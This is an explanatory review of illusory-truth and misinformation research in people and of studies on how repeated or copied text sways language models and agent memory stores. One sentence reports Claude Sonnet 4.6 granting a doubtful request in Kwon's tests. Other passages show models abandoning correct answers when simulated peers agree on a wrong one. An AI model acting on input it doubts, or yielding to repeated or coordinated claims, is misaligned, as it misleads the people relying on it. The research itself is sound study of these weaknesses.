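Mitchell and colleagues gave a labelled list to 16 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy people of the same age. The patients answered 55 per cent of the statements correctly and the healthy group 69 per cent. In this model, those scores imply an R of 0.10 for the patients and 0.38 for the healthy group. If F is 0.65 for both, the patients should accept about 59 per cent of the statements labelled false, compared with 40 per cent for the healthy group. The difference should be smaller for statements labelled true, with the patients accepting 69 per cent and the healthy group 78 per cent. Forgetting a "false" label causes more errors than forgetting a "true" one, because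 familiarity then makes the wrong answer more likely. In the experiment, the patients did reliably worse only on the statements labelled false.

When the statements had no labels, the patients seemed less susceptible to repetition than the healthy group. The patients judged 70 per cent of repeated statements and 54 per cent of new ones to be true, a difference of 16 points. The healthy group judged 77 and 43 per cent to be true, a difference of 34 points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the disease weakens familiarity as well as recollection. Opposite effects of the same illness on the error in the two tasks are good evidence for two processes. However, with 32 people, the difference between the groups on unlabelled statements fell just short of statistical significance.

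The same model can explain why false labels sometimes fail and sometimes reverse the effect. If people accept 43 per cent of new statements and F is 0.65, a statement labelled false will seem truer than a new one only when people recall fewer than about a third of the labels. *Clarifying the Illusory Truth Effect*, a master's thesis (Koger, 2026), reports such a reversal. In the experiment, 102 people saw each statement three times, and half of the statements were labelled true or false. A week later, repetition had made the statements labelled false seem less true and the unlabelled ones seem truer.

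Koger had also predicted that people with poorer memory for sources would show a larger illusory truth effect, but they did not. If people believed repeated statements because they forgot encountering them in the experiment and credited a better source, the effect should also have grown over the month in Henderson and colleagues' study, and it did not. Forgetting the source can make a discredited claim believable, as in the sleeper effect, but ordinary repetition can make a statement seem truer without such forgetting.

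### When people already know better

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even when it contradicts something people know. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found this effect in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, using statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects only statements people know nothing about, but people can have the right answer in memory and fail to look for it, much like the distracted students in the false-fame experiment.

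Fazio and colleagues compared two multinomial models, which differ in what people consult first. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that they rely on fluency, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have neither. For a false statement:

Fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)·G

Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)·G]

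Suppose the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge (K) is 0.9, the probability of guessing "true" (G) is 0.5, and repetition raises the probability of relying on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.3. If people consult fluency first, their acceptance of a falsehood rises from about 15 to 34 per cent. If they consult knowledge first, it rises only from 5.5 to 6.5 per cent, because they use fluency only in the few cases where retrieval fails. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better.

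*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. The original knowledge-first model assumed that people retrieve knowledge equally easily for true and false statements. But a true statement resembles the stored fact, while a false one requires the person to recall a different fact and compare the two. When the researchers allowed for this difference, the two models did about equally well on seven earlier data sets.

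They then tested 198 people with statements that were true, plausibly false or obviously false. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements, at 0.37 standard deviations, followed by 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for obvious ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model fitted them badly. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not" before the claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine. Relevant hints made people much more accurate but did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition. Even the better model did not fit these results well.

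People therefore probably use their knowledge first when it comes to mind easily, but it often doesn't, so repetition can make a claim seem truer even when they know enough to reject it. Greater cognitive ability or effort doesn't reliably prevent this, since the effect appears across ability levels and persists when experimenters pay people for accuracy.

### When repetition is evidence

Believing a repeated claim can be reasonable. Bayes' rule shows when:

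odds after hearing it again = odds before × P(hearing it again, if true) / P(hearing it again, if false)

Suppose someone hears a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and a true claim is twice as likely as a false one to reach them again from a second, independent source. Hearing it from that source raises the probability that it is true from 50 to 67 per cent. A third such source raises it to 80 per cent. But if the second speaker copies the first, a false claim is as likely to be repeated as a true one, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

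In laboratory studies, the experimenter decides which statements to repeat, so seeing one twice is no evidence that it is true. People may trust repeated statements out of a habit that works well elsewhere, because most of what they hear is true and accurate accounts tend to agree.

Even so, the habit of believing repeated statements follows the strength of memory more closely than the strength of the evidence. Evidence from a second source would be worth as much after a month as on the first day, but Henderson and colleagues found that the effect of repetition shrank with each longer delay. If people were weighing repetition as evidence, they should also trust it less where most statements are false. Ye and colleagues found about the same effect whatever the proportion of false statements, though participants may not have known the proportion.

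People sometimes discount a repeated claim when the motive for repeating it is plain. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback, who gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme in which the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Their analysis suggested that repetition made the claim more believable, but also led readers to suspect an attempt at persuasion and trust the speaker less, which lowered their belief in the claim.

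## What repetition does to a language model's judgement

A statement can seem truer to a person who reads it again weeks later, but a language model with fixed weights carries nothing over between conversations. Experimenters studying repetition in models therefore have to put both readings in the same context window.

### From GPT-3 to a simulated news feed

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the human experiment on GPT-3, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. They wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", and compared 1,000 people with 1,000 simulated participants. Each participant rated 32 statements, then a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. The model's second prompt began with a summary of its earlier ratings.

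Participants rated statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful a statement was). If they had first rated a statement for something other than truth, they later rated it as more true than new statements. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, the increase was 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. There was no increase in either group when the first rating was also for truth. GPT-3 may have simply repeated its earlier truth rating, which was in the prompt.

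Asking about several qualities matters because people tend to like things more after encountering them, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If repetition raised every rating, a higher truth rating might reflect only a general preference for familiar statements. Griffin and colleagues found that repetition did not increase the other three ratings, for people or for GPT-3.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four small, newer models on the same 100 statements. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts each appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 in the same context window. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings.

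Repetition may affect doubtful and believable statements differently, so they described the change with an equation adapted from the GPT-3 study:

r' = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

Here r is a statement's average rating when it is new, r' is its average rating after repetition, and 4 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is the change in rating for a statement that starts at the midpoint. The tilt is how much that change grows or shrinks for each point the statement starts above the midpoint.

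Suppose the offset is 0.9 and the tilt is −0.3. A statement that starts at 4 rises by 0.9, to 4.9. One that starts at 2 rises by 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, to 3.5, and one that starts at 6 rises by only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, to 6.3. With a negative tilt, repetition raises the ratings of the least believable claims the most. Three of the four models had a negative tilt for truth, as did GPT-3 and the people in the earlier study.

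The table shows the average change in each rating after repetition.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose the most, and that Qwen shows a mere-exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, which fits neither effect. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change reliably, and it rated repeated posts as less interesting.

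The conclusion about Gemma is stronger than the evidence supports. Repetition changed only truth ratings in people, but it also made Gemma rate statements as considerably more important and more cheerful. For statements that started at the midpoint of the scale, Gemma's importance ratings rose about as much as its truth ratings. Much of the increase in truth ratings may therefore come from a general tendency to rate familiar statements higher.

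The choice of surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves. Identical runs gave practically identical ratings, even at a setting meant to make the models more random, so the 336,000 ratings amount to far fewer independent observations. The models could also comment on posts or share them, so some of the effect may come from staying consistent with their own earlier reactions.

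### A weak source repeated

When an agent has to choose between contradictory claims, as it often does, repetition competes with source quality. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used facts about fictional people, buildings and organisations so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose answer A or B.

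To measure a preference for a source, they compared the model's answers with and without source names:

preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

For example, a model might give A a probability of 50 per cent when neither table has a source, and 62 per cent when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability from the second removes any preference for the answer itself. Schuster and colleagues also presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour an option based on whether it comes first or second.

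Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users. The experimenters then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the average preference changed.

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users' identical tables, shown separately | 33.9 |
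| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 |

Showing the table twice made all 13 models favour the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once but two users shared it, the models still preferred the government. Repeating the table added about 30 points, while a second user added only about 6 if the table appeared once and about 4 if it appeared twice. A careful reader would ignore the second copy and ask whether the second user had independent information.

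Schuster and colleagues prompted the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. These instructions weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of a repeated social media claim from 33.2 to 7.2 points. When the repeated claim had no source, the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, though the model also lost about a quarter of its original preference for the government. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to new types of source, but nobody has shown that the method works for larger models or longer documents.

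The test made models choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning first. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) points out that repetition can act as a tiebreaker in this kind of test, and that the repeated material was all exact copies. Schuster and colleagues included the option "Can't be answered" in their test of source preferences, where most models seldom chose it, but not in the test of repetition.

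Repetition may matter less when a model already has evidence on both sides. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models that had read one supporting and one opposing document needed more evidence to change their answers than models relying only on their training. Further paraphrases soon had little additional effect, while distinct documents kept more of their influence.

### Copies counted as confirmations

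Counting copies of a report as independent evidence can make an agent much too confident. Suppose the client is as likely as not to prefer Friday delivery, and a report of two Friday deliveries is three times as likely if they do as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the report raises the odds from 1 to 3, a probability of 75 per cent. Three copies of the report should leave the probability at 75 per cent, but an agent that counts them as independent multiplies the odds by 3 each time and reaches odds of 27, or about 96 per cent. It might then book a Friday delivery when it would otherwise have asked the client.

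In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models make this error when no other claim contradicts the repeated one. They showed four models news reports from invented outlets and asked whether a claim was true. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims about invented people that each model accepted. Except where noted, each report came from a different outlet.

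| What the model read | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, same outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten copies | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

Copies made Llama and phi4 far more likely to accept a claim. Gemini Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report, and the rise for Gemini Pro was small enough to be due to chance. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, as expected, because they had no other way to tell which claims were true.

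Believing three outlets more than one is reasonable if each has investigated the claim. The note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story removed that justification, but it made no reliable difference to Llama's or phi4's judgements. Gemini Pro overreacted to the note, rejecting every claim, true or false, although it had accepted 64 per cent of the false ones after a single report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than a reason to count three reports as one.

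These models also had to choose between two answers, so Metales and colleagues repeated part of the test with an "Unsure" option. Showing the models three copies of a report instead of one still raised phi4's acceptance from 33 to 96 per cent and Gemini Pro's from 11 to 59 per cent, so forced choice does not explain the effect.

Repetition can also harm a judgement by outweighing other evidence. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a model received evidence from a group of agents. Sentences known to only one agent appeared once, while sentences the agents shared appeared up to eight times. On a set of puzzles, eight copies of the shared sentences reduced correct answers from 75 to 25 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 54 to 9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B. On another set of group problems, correct answers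 fell from 78 to 70 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 67 to 44 per cent for Olmo-3-7B.

Stronger models can avoid double counting when the prompt states how reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave six models problems about an unknown yes-or-no fact. Two sources each supplied three reports, and each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. The prompt stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other, from independent to fully dependent, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly.

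Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of that probability in all but 3 of their 5,952 answers. The weaker models did much worse. Three fully dependent reports are worth one independent report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth 2.9 independent reports, Qwen 2.5 32B as worth 3.4, and Gemma 3 27B as worth 5.5. In the Friday example, a weight of 2.9 would produce almost exactly the mistaken 96 per cent. GPT-6 Luna erred in the other direction and often repeated the starting probability. Only Opus and Sol had step-by-step reasoning switched on, so the difference may not be due to model strength alone.

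Agents seldom know exactly how their evidence is related. In an exploratory test, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description. Opus and Sol had matched the perfect reasoner in all 998 cases with the figures, but matched it in 319 and 435 cases with the description. The models could not be expected to match it exactly without the figures, and both still weighted the reports according to the degree of dependence.

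Telling a model to count each source once is not a safe substitute for this information. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence.

Dependence between sources can also be hard to see in the text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents may share a model family, a document collection or a tool, so their three messages may provide much less independent information than they appear to.

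### Predictable text and the feeling of ease

People may judge repeated statements truer because repetition makes them easier to process. The nearest equivalent of this ease in a language model is probably how well it predicts the text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the probability a model assigns to a sentence rises the more often the sentence has appeared in the preceding text, an effect researchers call self-reinforcement. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repetition raised the probability of even sentences made of random tokens from near zero to near 100 per cent.

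This resembles the first half of the fluency explanation, since repetition makes text easier to predict even when it is false or meaningless. The second half is that people take ease as a sign of truth. These experiments didn't test for that, because they measured only the model's prediction that a sentence would appear again, not whether it judged the sentence true.

The results on repeated claims give the second half mixed support. In the test by Schuster and colleagues, repeating a table mattered much more than adding a source. This fits an explanation based on predictability, but it would also fit a simple tendency to choose the answer that appears most often.

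Predictability explains the results from Metales and colleagues less well. Three copies of a report should be about equally predictable whether one outlet or three published them, but Llama accepted none of the claims with one outlet and 71 per cent with three. Ten copies should be at least as predictable as three, yet Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after reading ten. Gemini Pro accepted more claims when the wording differed, although identical text should be easier to predict. These models seem to respond to signs of separate sources, such as different outlets or different wording, without checking whether the sources are independent.

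A better test would make a claim more predictable without repeating it, much as psychologists used clearer typefaces to make claims easier for people to read. Researchers could also show a model many examples in which predictable statements are false, then check whether the effect of repetition reverses, as it did in people. Without such evidence, self-reinforcement is a plausible counterpart of fluency but not an established cause of higher truth ratings in models.

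### One note read in a hundred sessions

A clerk who had read the note "client prefers Friday delivery" a hundred times would find it very familiar. If an agent's memory system loads that note in a hundred separate sessions, the note has the same influence in the last session as in the first, as long as the weights and the rest of the context window stay the same, apart from any randomness in how the model picks its words. In the study by Henderson and colleagues, the effect of repetition on people shrank over a month. A note's influence on the model does not fade with age, unless its date or the other text leads the model to discount it.

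Repetition can still build up if the agent writes new notes based on the old one, such as "booked Friday, as client prefers", and a later search returns them together. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) uses the term "Memory Echo" for the extra exposure that information from one source gains when an agent repeatedly retrieves and rewrites it without new evidence.

Groups of agents can create the same kind of false support. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) warns that agents may agree because they share prompts, tools or earlier text. If a memory system treats their agreement as confirmation and saves the claim, any error they share stays in memory.

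One remedy is to remove the extra copies. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which false claims arrived with ten copies each, and showed four models only one report from each group of copies that a detector had linked. This lowered the share of copied false claims the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims by at most about 4 points. It helped Gemini Flash least, because that model usually accepted a claim after a single report.

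Removing duplicates does not help if the remaining copy is false and the agent trusts it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), the memory product mem0 merged 67 per cent of the entries it admitted in tests with Gemma and 86 per cent in tests with Llama. Most of the merged entries were false and matched a false belief already in the store. The store still held a false belief in about 60 per cent of the tests with either model, almost the same share as without merging.

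Rewritten notes are also hard to recognise as copies. Metales and colleagues used a text-matching detector that linked 92 per cent of lightly edited news reports to their originals, but none of the reports that a language model had reworded. Consolidation routinely rewords notes, so a memory system needs to record which earlier notes each new one came from. An engineer can then delete the derived notes and remove their influence completely, which isn't possible with a person who has read a claim repeatedly.

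Further training is different because it changes the model's weights, so its effect remains after the text is gone. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 on statements but decided that this was more like learning facts at school than briefly encountering a claim. It is unclear how much the number of repetitions matters. When Metales and colleagues trained a small model on their simulated news, it absorbed 86 per cent of the lies about invented people when trained on every copy and 83 per cent when trained on each claim once, a difference that could be due to chance. They also cite work by Churina and colleagues in which false beliefs became much more common as the share of false claims in the training text rose.

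## How later information changes the record of an event

Suppose a client phones to ask for Tuesday delivery, and the clerk hears the day correctly. A week later, the clerk reads a single email from the carrier that wrongly mentions "the client's Friday slot". A month after that, the clerk is sure that the client asked for Friday on the call.

This is the misinformation effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. They still disagree about what happens to the original detail. Tuesday may be gone from the clerk's memory, still there but hard to retrieve, or never stored. An engineer can settle the same question for an agent's notes by inspecting the store.

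### A stop sign and a yield sign

In the standard experiment, people see an event, receive misleading information about it, and then take a memory test. In the best-known version, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978, *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*) showed 195 students 30 slides, for about three seconds each. In the slides, a red Datsun turns at a junction and knocks down a pedestrian. Half the students saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the other half saw it at a yield sign.

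The students then answered 20 questions. One question was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign, and it named the correct sign for 95 students and the wrong one for the other 100. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students saw pairs of slides and picked the one from the original series. The right sign was chosen by 75 per cent of students who had the correct question and 41 per cent of those who had the misleading one. Students who had forgotten the sign and were guessing would be right half the time, so a score below 50 per cent suggests that some students chose the sign named in the question.

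They might have done so to please the experimenters. To check, Loftus and colleagues ran the experiment again with 90 students and asked a third of them a question that mentioned no sign. Those students chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent after a correct mention and 43 per cent after a misleading one. The experimenters then explained the study's purpose and asked everyone which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong slide, only 2 now got both answers right. Few of them, then, had knowingly chosen the wrong slide, although some may have wanted their later answers to be consistent with that choice.

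A larger experiment, with 648 students, varied when the misleading question was asked. When it came straight after the slides, 46 per cent chose the right sign, averaged over tests between 20 minutes and a week later. When it came just before the test, only 31.5 per cent did. By then the memory of the slides had weakened and the question was fresh. Students misled just before the test were also more confident when wrong than when right, the reverse of the usual pattern.

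The misinformation effect has replicated well. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants and estimates an average effect of g = 0.735, about twice the average that Ye and colleagues found for illusory truth. This comparison is rough because the first figure measures accuracy and the second measures ratings of truth. Results also vary so much between studies that the meta-analysis suggests treating the misinformation effect as a family of related phenomena.

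### What happened to the stop sign

Loftus and colleagues saw two ways to explain their results. The question might have altered the original memory, replacing the stop sign with a yield sign. Or people might have had both signs in memory and recalled the newer one. They concluded that they could not tell from their data which explanation was right. Someone who fails to recall the stop sign today may recall it tomorrow, or with a better cue, so failing to recall it cannot prove that the memory is gone.

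In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the experiment did not show any damage to memory. Some people never notice the sign, or forget it before they reach the questionnaire. They have no reason to doubt the questionnaire when it mentions a yield sign, so they choose that sign on the test. Others may remember both signs but trust the questionnaire more than their own memory.

Loftus and colleagues had earlier asked 90 people to fill in a diagram of the scene shortly after seeing the slides. When the diagram included a car at the junction, which drew attention to the right spot, 60 per cent correctly added the stop sign and 52 per cent the yield sign. Many people had clearly stored the sign, but a large minority may not have.

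Accepting a misleading description can lower test scores even if nobody loses a memory. Suppose that 40 per cent of people remember a detail and the other 60 per cent guess between two options. Half of the guesses are right, so the total score is 70 per cent. Now suppose that half of those who don't remember accept a misleading description and choose the wrong option. The remaining 30 per cent still guess, and the score falls to 40 + 15 = 55 per cent. In an experiment with other objects, such as a pair of skis that a later description replaced with a shovel, Loftus and colleagues found similar scores of 71 per cent without misleading information and 55 per cent with it.

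McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. Someone who had seen a hammer and then read about a screwdriver had to choose between the hammer and a wrench. Because the screwdriver was not an option, people who had accepted the suggestion only because they didn't remember the hammer would have to guess, just as they would have without the suggestion. In the example above, both groups should then score 70 per cent. If reading about the screwdriver had instead erased the hammer from half of the memories that contained it, only 20 per cent would still remember it, 80 per cent would guess, and the misled group would score 60 per cent. McCloskey and Zaragoza found that misled people did about as well as those who had not been misled.

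That is good evidence against widespread erasure, but misinformation may still do some harm to memory. In a later experiment with the same kind of test, misled people were as accurate as others but slower, whether they chose the right option or the wrong one, so something was interfering with their answers. The meta-analysis also counts against a pure acceptance account. If misinformation only filled gaps, it should do least harm where people remember the event best, but the effect was larger in studies where people who had not been misled were more accurate. These studies differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at most.

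Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, returned to the original design in *The misinformation effect* (2026). Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often. In a second experiment, people chose from four options instead of two and bet points on their answers, which gave them a reason to report what they remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so a wish to comply explains only part of it.

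In a third experiment, Wiechert and colleagues gave people the misleading information before the event instead of after it. If people report the wrong sign because it is more active in memory, the order should matter little. If later information overwrites earlier information or blocks access to it, the effect should disappear, because the real sign now comes later. The effect did disappear, and the researchers take this as support for overwriting or blocking, though they caution that changing the order may have affected the answers in some other way. Earlier experiments with the order reversed found errors when the test used words but not when it used pictures.

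Compliance and acceptance explain some of the misinformation effect, and interference with the original memory probably explains some of the rest. No one yet knows whether that interference ever destroys a memory in a healthy person.

### Asking where a detail came from

In most of these tests, people judge which detail is correct. In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson, who helped originate the source-monitoring framework, asked about the source instead. People looked at a picture and then read a description of it. For some of them, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Half then took an ordinary yes-or-no test of whether each object had been in the picture. The others said whether they had seen each object in the picture, read about it, both or neither.

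Misled people often claimed on the yes-or-no test to have seen objects they had only read about, but on the source test they did so no more often than people who had read an accurate description. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people, an age group that tends to have poorer memory for sources.

People who can say they read about an object remember its source, so those who made the error on the yes-or-no test had probably not forgotten it either. A question about the source made people check where the familiarity came from. Without that question, those who made the error answered from familiarity alone, like the distracted students who took Sebastian Weisdorf for a celebrity.

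The description added objects to the scene without replacing any, so the result cannot show whether the yield sign erased the memory of the stop sign. People also read the description right after seeing the picture, while real witnesses may testify months later, when they may no longer remember where a detail came from. Asking people about the source does not always prevent errors, either. In an experiment by Karen Mitchell and Zaragoza, people watched a police training film and then encountered false suggestions about it once or three times. Even on a source test, they were more likely to claim they had seen a suggested detail in the film if they had encountered the suggestion three times rather than once.

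### Three interviews and three witnesses

Mitchell and Zaragoza's result raises the question of why repeating misinformation makes it more harmful. In many studies of repetition, several people each give the false detail, so the witness hears it both more often and from more sources. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) separated the number of repetitions from the number of sources in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*.

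Participants watched a 20-minute excerpt from a television drama about a bank robbery, then read three witness interviews containing false details, such as the wrong name for the bank. Some participants read each false detail in all three interviews, and others read it in only one. Independently of this repetition, the three interviews came from either one witness or three. On the final test, participants chose between the true detail and the false one.

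In the first experiment, 267 students read transcripts of the interviews, and only a handwritten number on the cover page identified the witness. Readers might have overlooked the number, so in the second experiment 268 people watched the interviews on video, delivered by actresses with different hair, voices and mannerisms. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about details that the interviews got wrong. Among people who met each false detail only once, some met them all in a single interview and others met them spread over the three. Each experiment therefore has two comparisons, both using the same groups of people who met the false details repeatedly.

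| Interviews and comparison group | Detail given once | Detail given three times | One witness | Three witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, all in one interview | 56 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| Written, spread over three | 56 | 46 | 51 | 51 |
| Video, all in one interview | 61 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
| Video, spread over three | 57 | 54 | 57 | 54 |

People were right about 70 per cent of the time when the interviews left a detail out. Repeating a false detail reliably lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but adding witnesses made no reliable difference in any. When O'Donnell and colleagues combined 19 results from 12 studies, repetition had an average effect of g = 0.38. The average effect for the number of witnesses was −0.01, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.18 to 0.15. The witness average includes only their own experiments and an earlier study by Jeffrey Foster and others, which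 had reached the same conclusion, and they could still have missed a small effect.

Three independent witnesses are much stronger evidence than one witness who repeats herself. O'Donnell and colleagues think that participants relied on how easily a detail came to mind rather than recalling how many people had mentioned it. They cite experiments by Weaver and others in which people read opinions from a focus group and judged an opinion more widely shared after reading it three times from the same named person. But O'Donnell and colleagues did not ask participants where a detail came from. Mitchell and Zaragoza did ask, and found that suggestions did more harm when participants received them on paper, on audiotape and on video than when they received them three times in one form.

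Misinformation also made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. People who were more confident were more often right about details that the interviews had left out. But for details that the interviews had got wrong, accuracy in the video experiment stayed near chance except at the highest level of confidence, and in the written experiment it stayed near chance at every level.

A second supporter had little effect on the language models in the study by Schuster and colleagues, whereas extra outlets had a strong effect on Llama 3.2 3B, so we can't predict from the human result how a given model will behave.

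Models can also change a correct answer when later speakers contradict it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from six simulated peers and asked again. When the peers disagreed with one another, the models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their correct answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9 per cent. The share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose less, from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent, when all six peers gave the correct answer. The difference between these two effects may be partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder.

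Results varied widely by model. With six wrong peers, Qwen 2.5 7B switched away from 95.5 per cent of its correct answers, but Gemma 2 9B did so for only 18.4 per cent. Each peer was both another speaker and another repetition of the answer, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The question and the model's first answer also stayed in the context window, so the model could have worked out the answer again, unlike a witness who has forgotten the sign.

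### When a correction leaves the error at work

In the continued influence effect, unlike the cases above, the false statement comes first and a correction follows. People often understand and remember the correction but still reason as if the false statement were true.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied how people use corrected information in 1994, with a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report stated that a closet had contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. People who had read both reports still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the thick smoke. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek set out to reproduce this finding in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*. They explain that a control group reads the same text without the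 false information, so if the first group relies on that information more, the difference must come from having read it.

One explanation is that a correction leaves people without a cause for the event. Once they are told there was no paint or gas, they can't explain the fire, so they fall back on the only cause they have heard. Johnson and Seifert found that a correction worked better when it came with another cause, such as evidence of arson. People may also have drawn conclusions from the false statement before it was corrected, and the correction does not automatically remove them.

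*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 results from 6,878 people, gives some support to this second explanation. Corrections had a large effect (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations), but the misinformation still influenced people afterwards (0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations). This remaining influence was stronger when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the false claim. Detailed corrections reduced belief more, but they were also associated with more lasting influence from the misinformation, which the paper describes as surprising.

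O'Donnell and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether a correction should restate the false claim. Restating it could backfire, since repetition makes misinformation more harmful. In some studies, people who saw a claim together with its correction later remembered the claim as true, as Skurnik's older adults did. In more recent studies, where the correction came after a delay, corrections worked better when they restated the claim.

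People here can have the correction in mind and still use the false statement, unlike in the sleeper effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did something similar in Kwon's tests when it noted the doubt about Alice and granted her request anyway. However, that doubt was part of the claim itself rather than a later correction.

### Notes that a store replaces

An agent's memory system needs a way to handle new information that conflicts with an old note. Suppose the store contains "3 March: client asked for Tuesday delivery", and the agent then reads an email from the carrier about a Friday slot. Some stores let the model edit existing notes, so it may change this one to "client asked for Friday delivery" and leave no record of the original. The new note gives the wrong day for the client's request and attributes the carrier's information to the client.

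In this case, the new information has clearly overwritten the old, which psychologists dispute happens in people. No cue, search or extra thought can recover "Tuesday" unless the system keeps a backup or a log of changes. An engineer can confirm the overwriting by comparing the two versions of the note, without a modified test.

Other stores are append-only, so the system never changes old notes. The Tuesday note stays when the system adds one about Friday. The overwriting account is false for these stores, but the agent may still act as if the Tuesday note had been overwritten, because retrieval returns only a few notes. A search for "Friday slot" may find the carrier's email but miss the client's request. This resembles the blocking account of human memory, in which the original memory exists but newer information keeps people from reaching it. Here too the cause can be inspected, and a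 search for "what did the client ask for" may find both notes.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation can also apply to agents. If the first session never saved the request for Tuesday, the carrier's email fills a gap rather than replacing an earlier record. The agent would behave the same way in all three cases, but the remedies would differ. One system needs to keep old versions, another needs better retrieval, and the last needs to record more in the first place.

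### A pot that was empty all along

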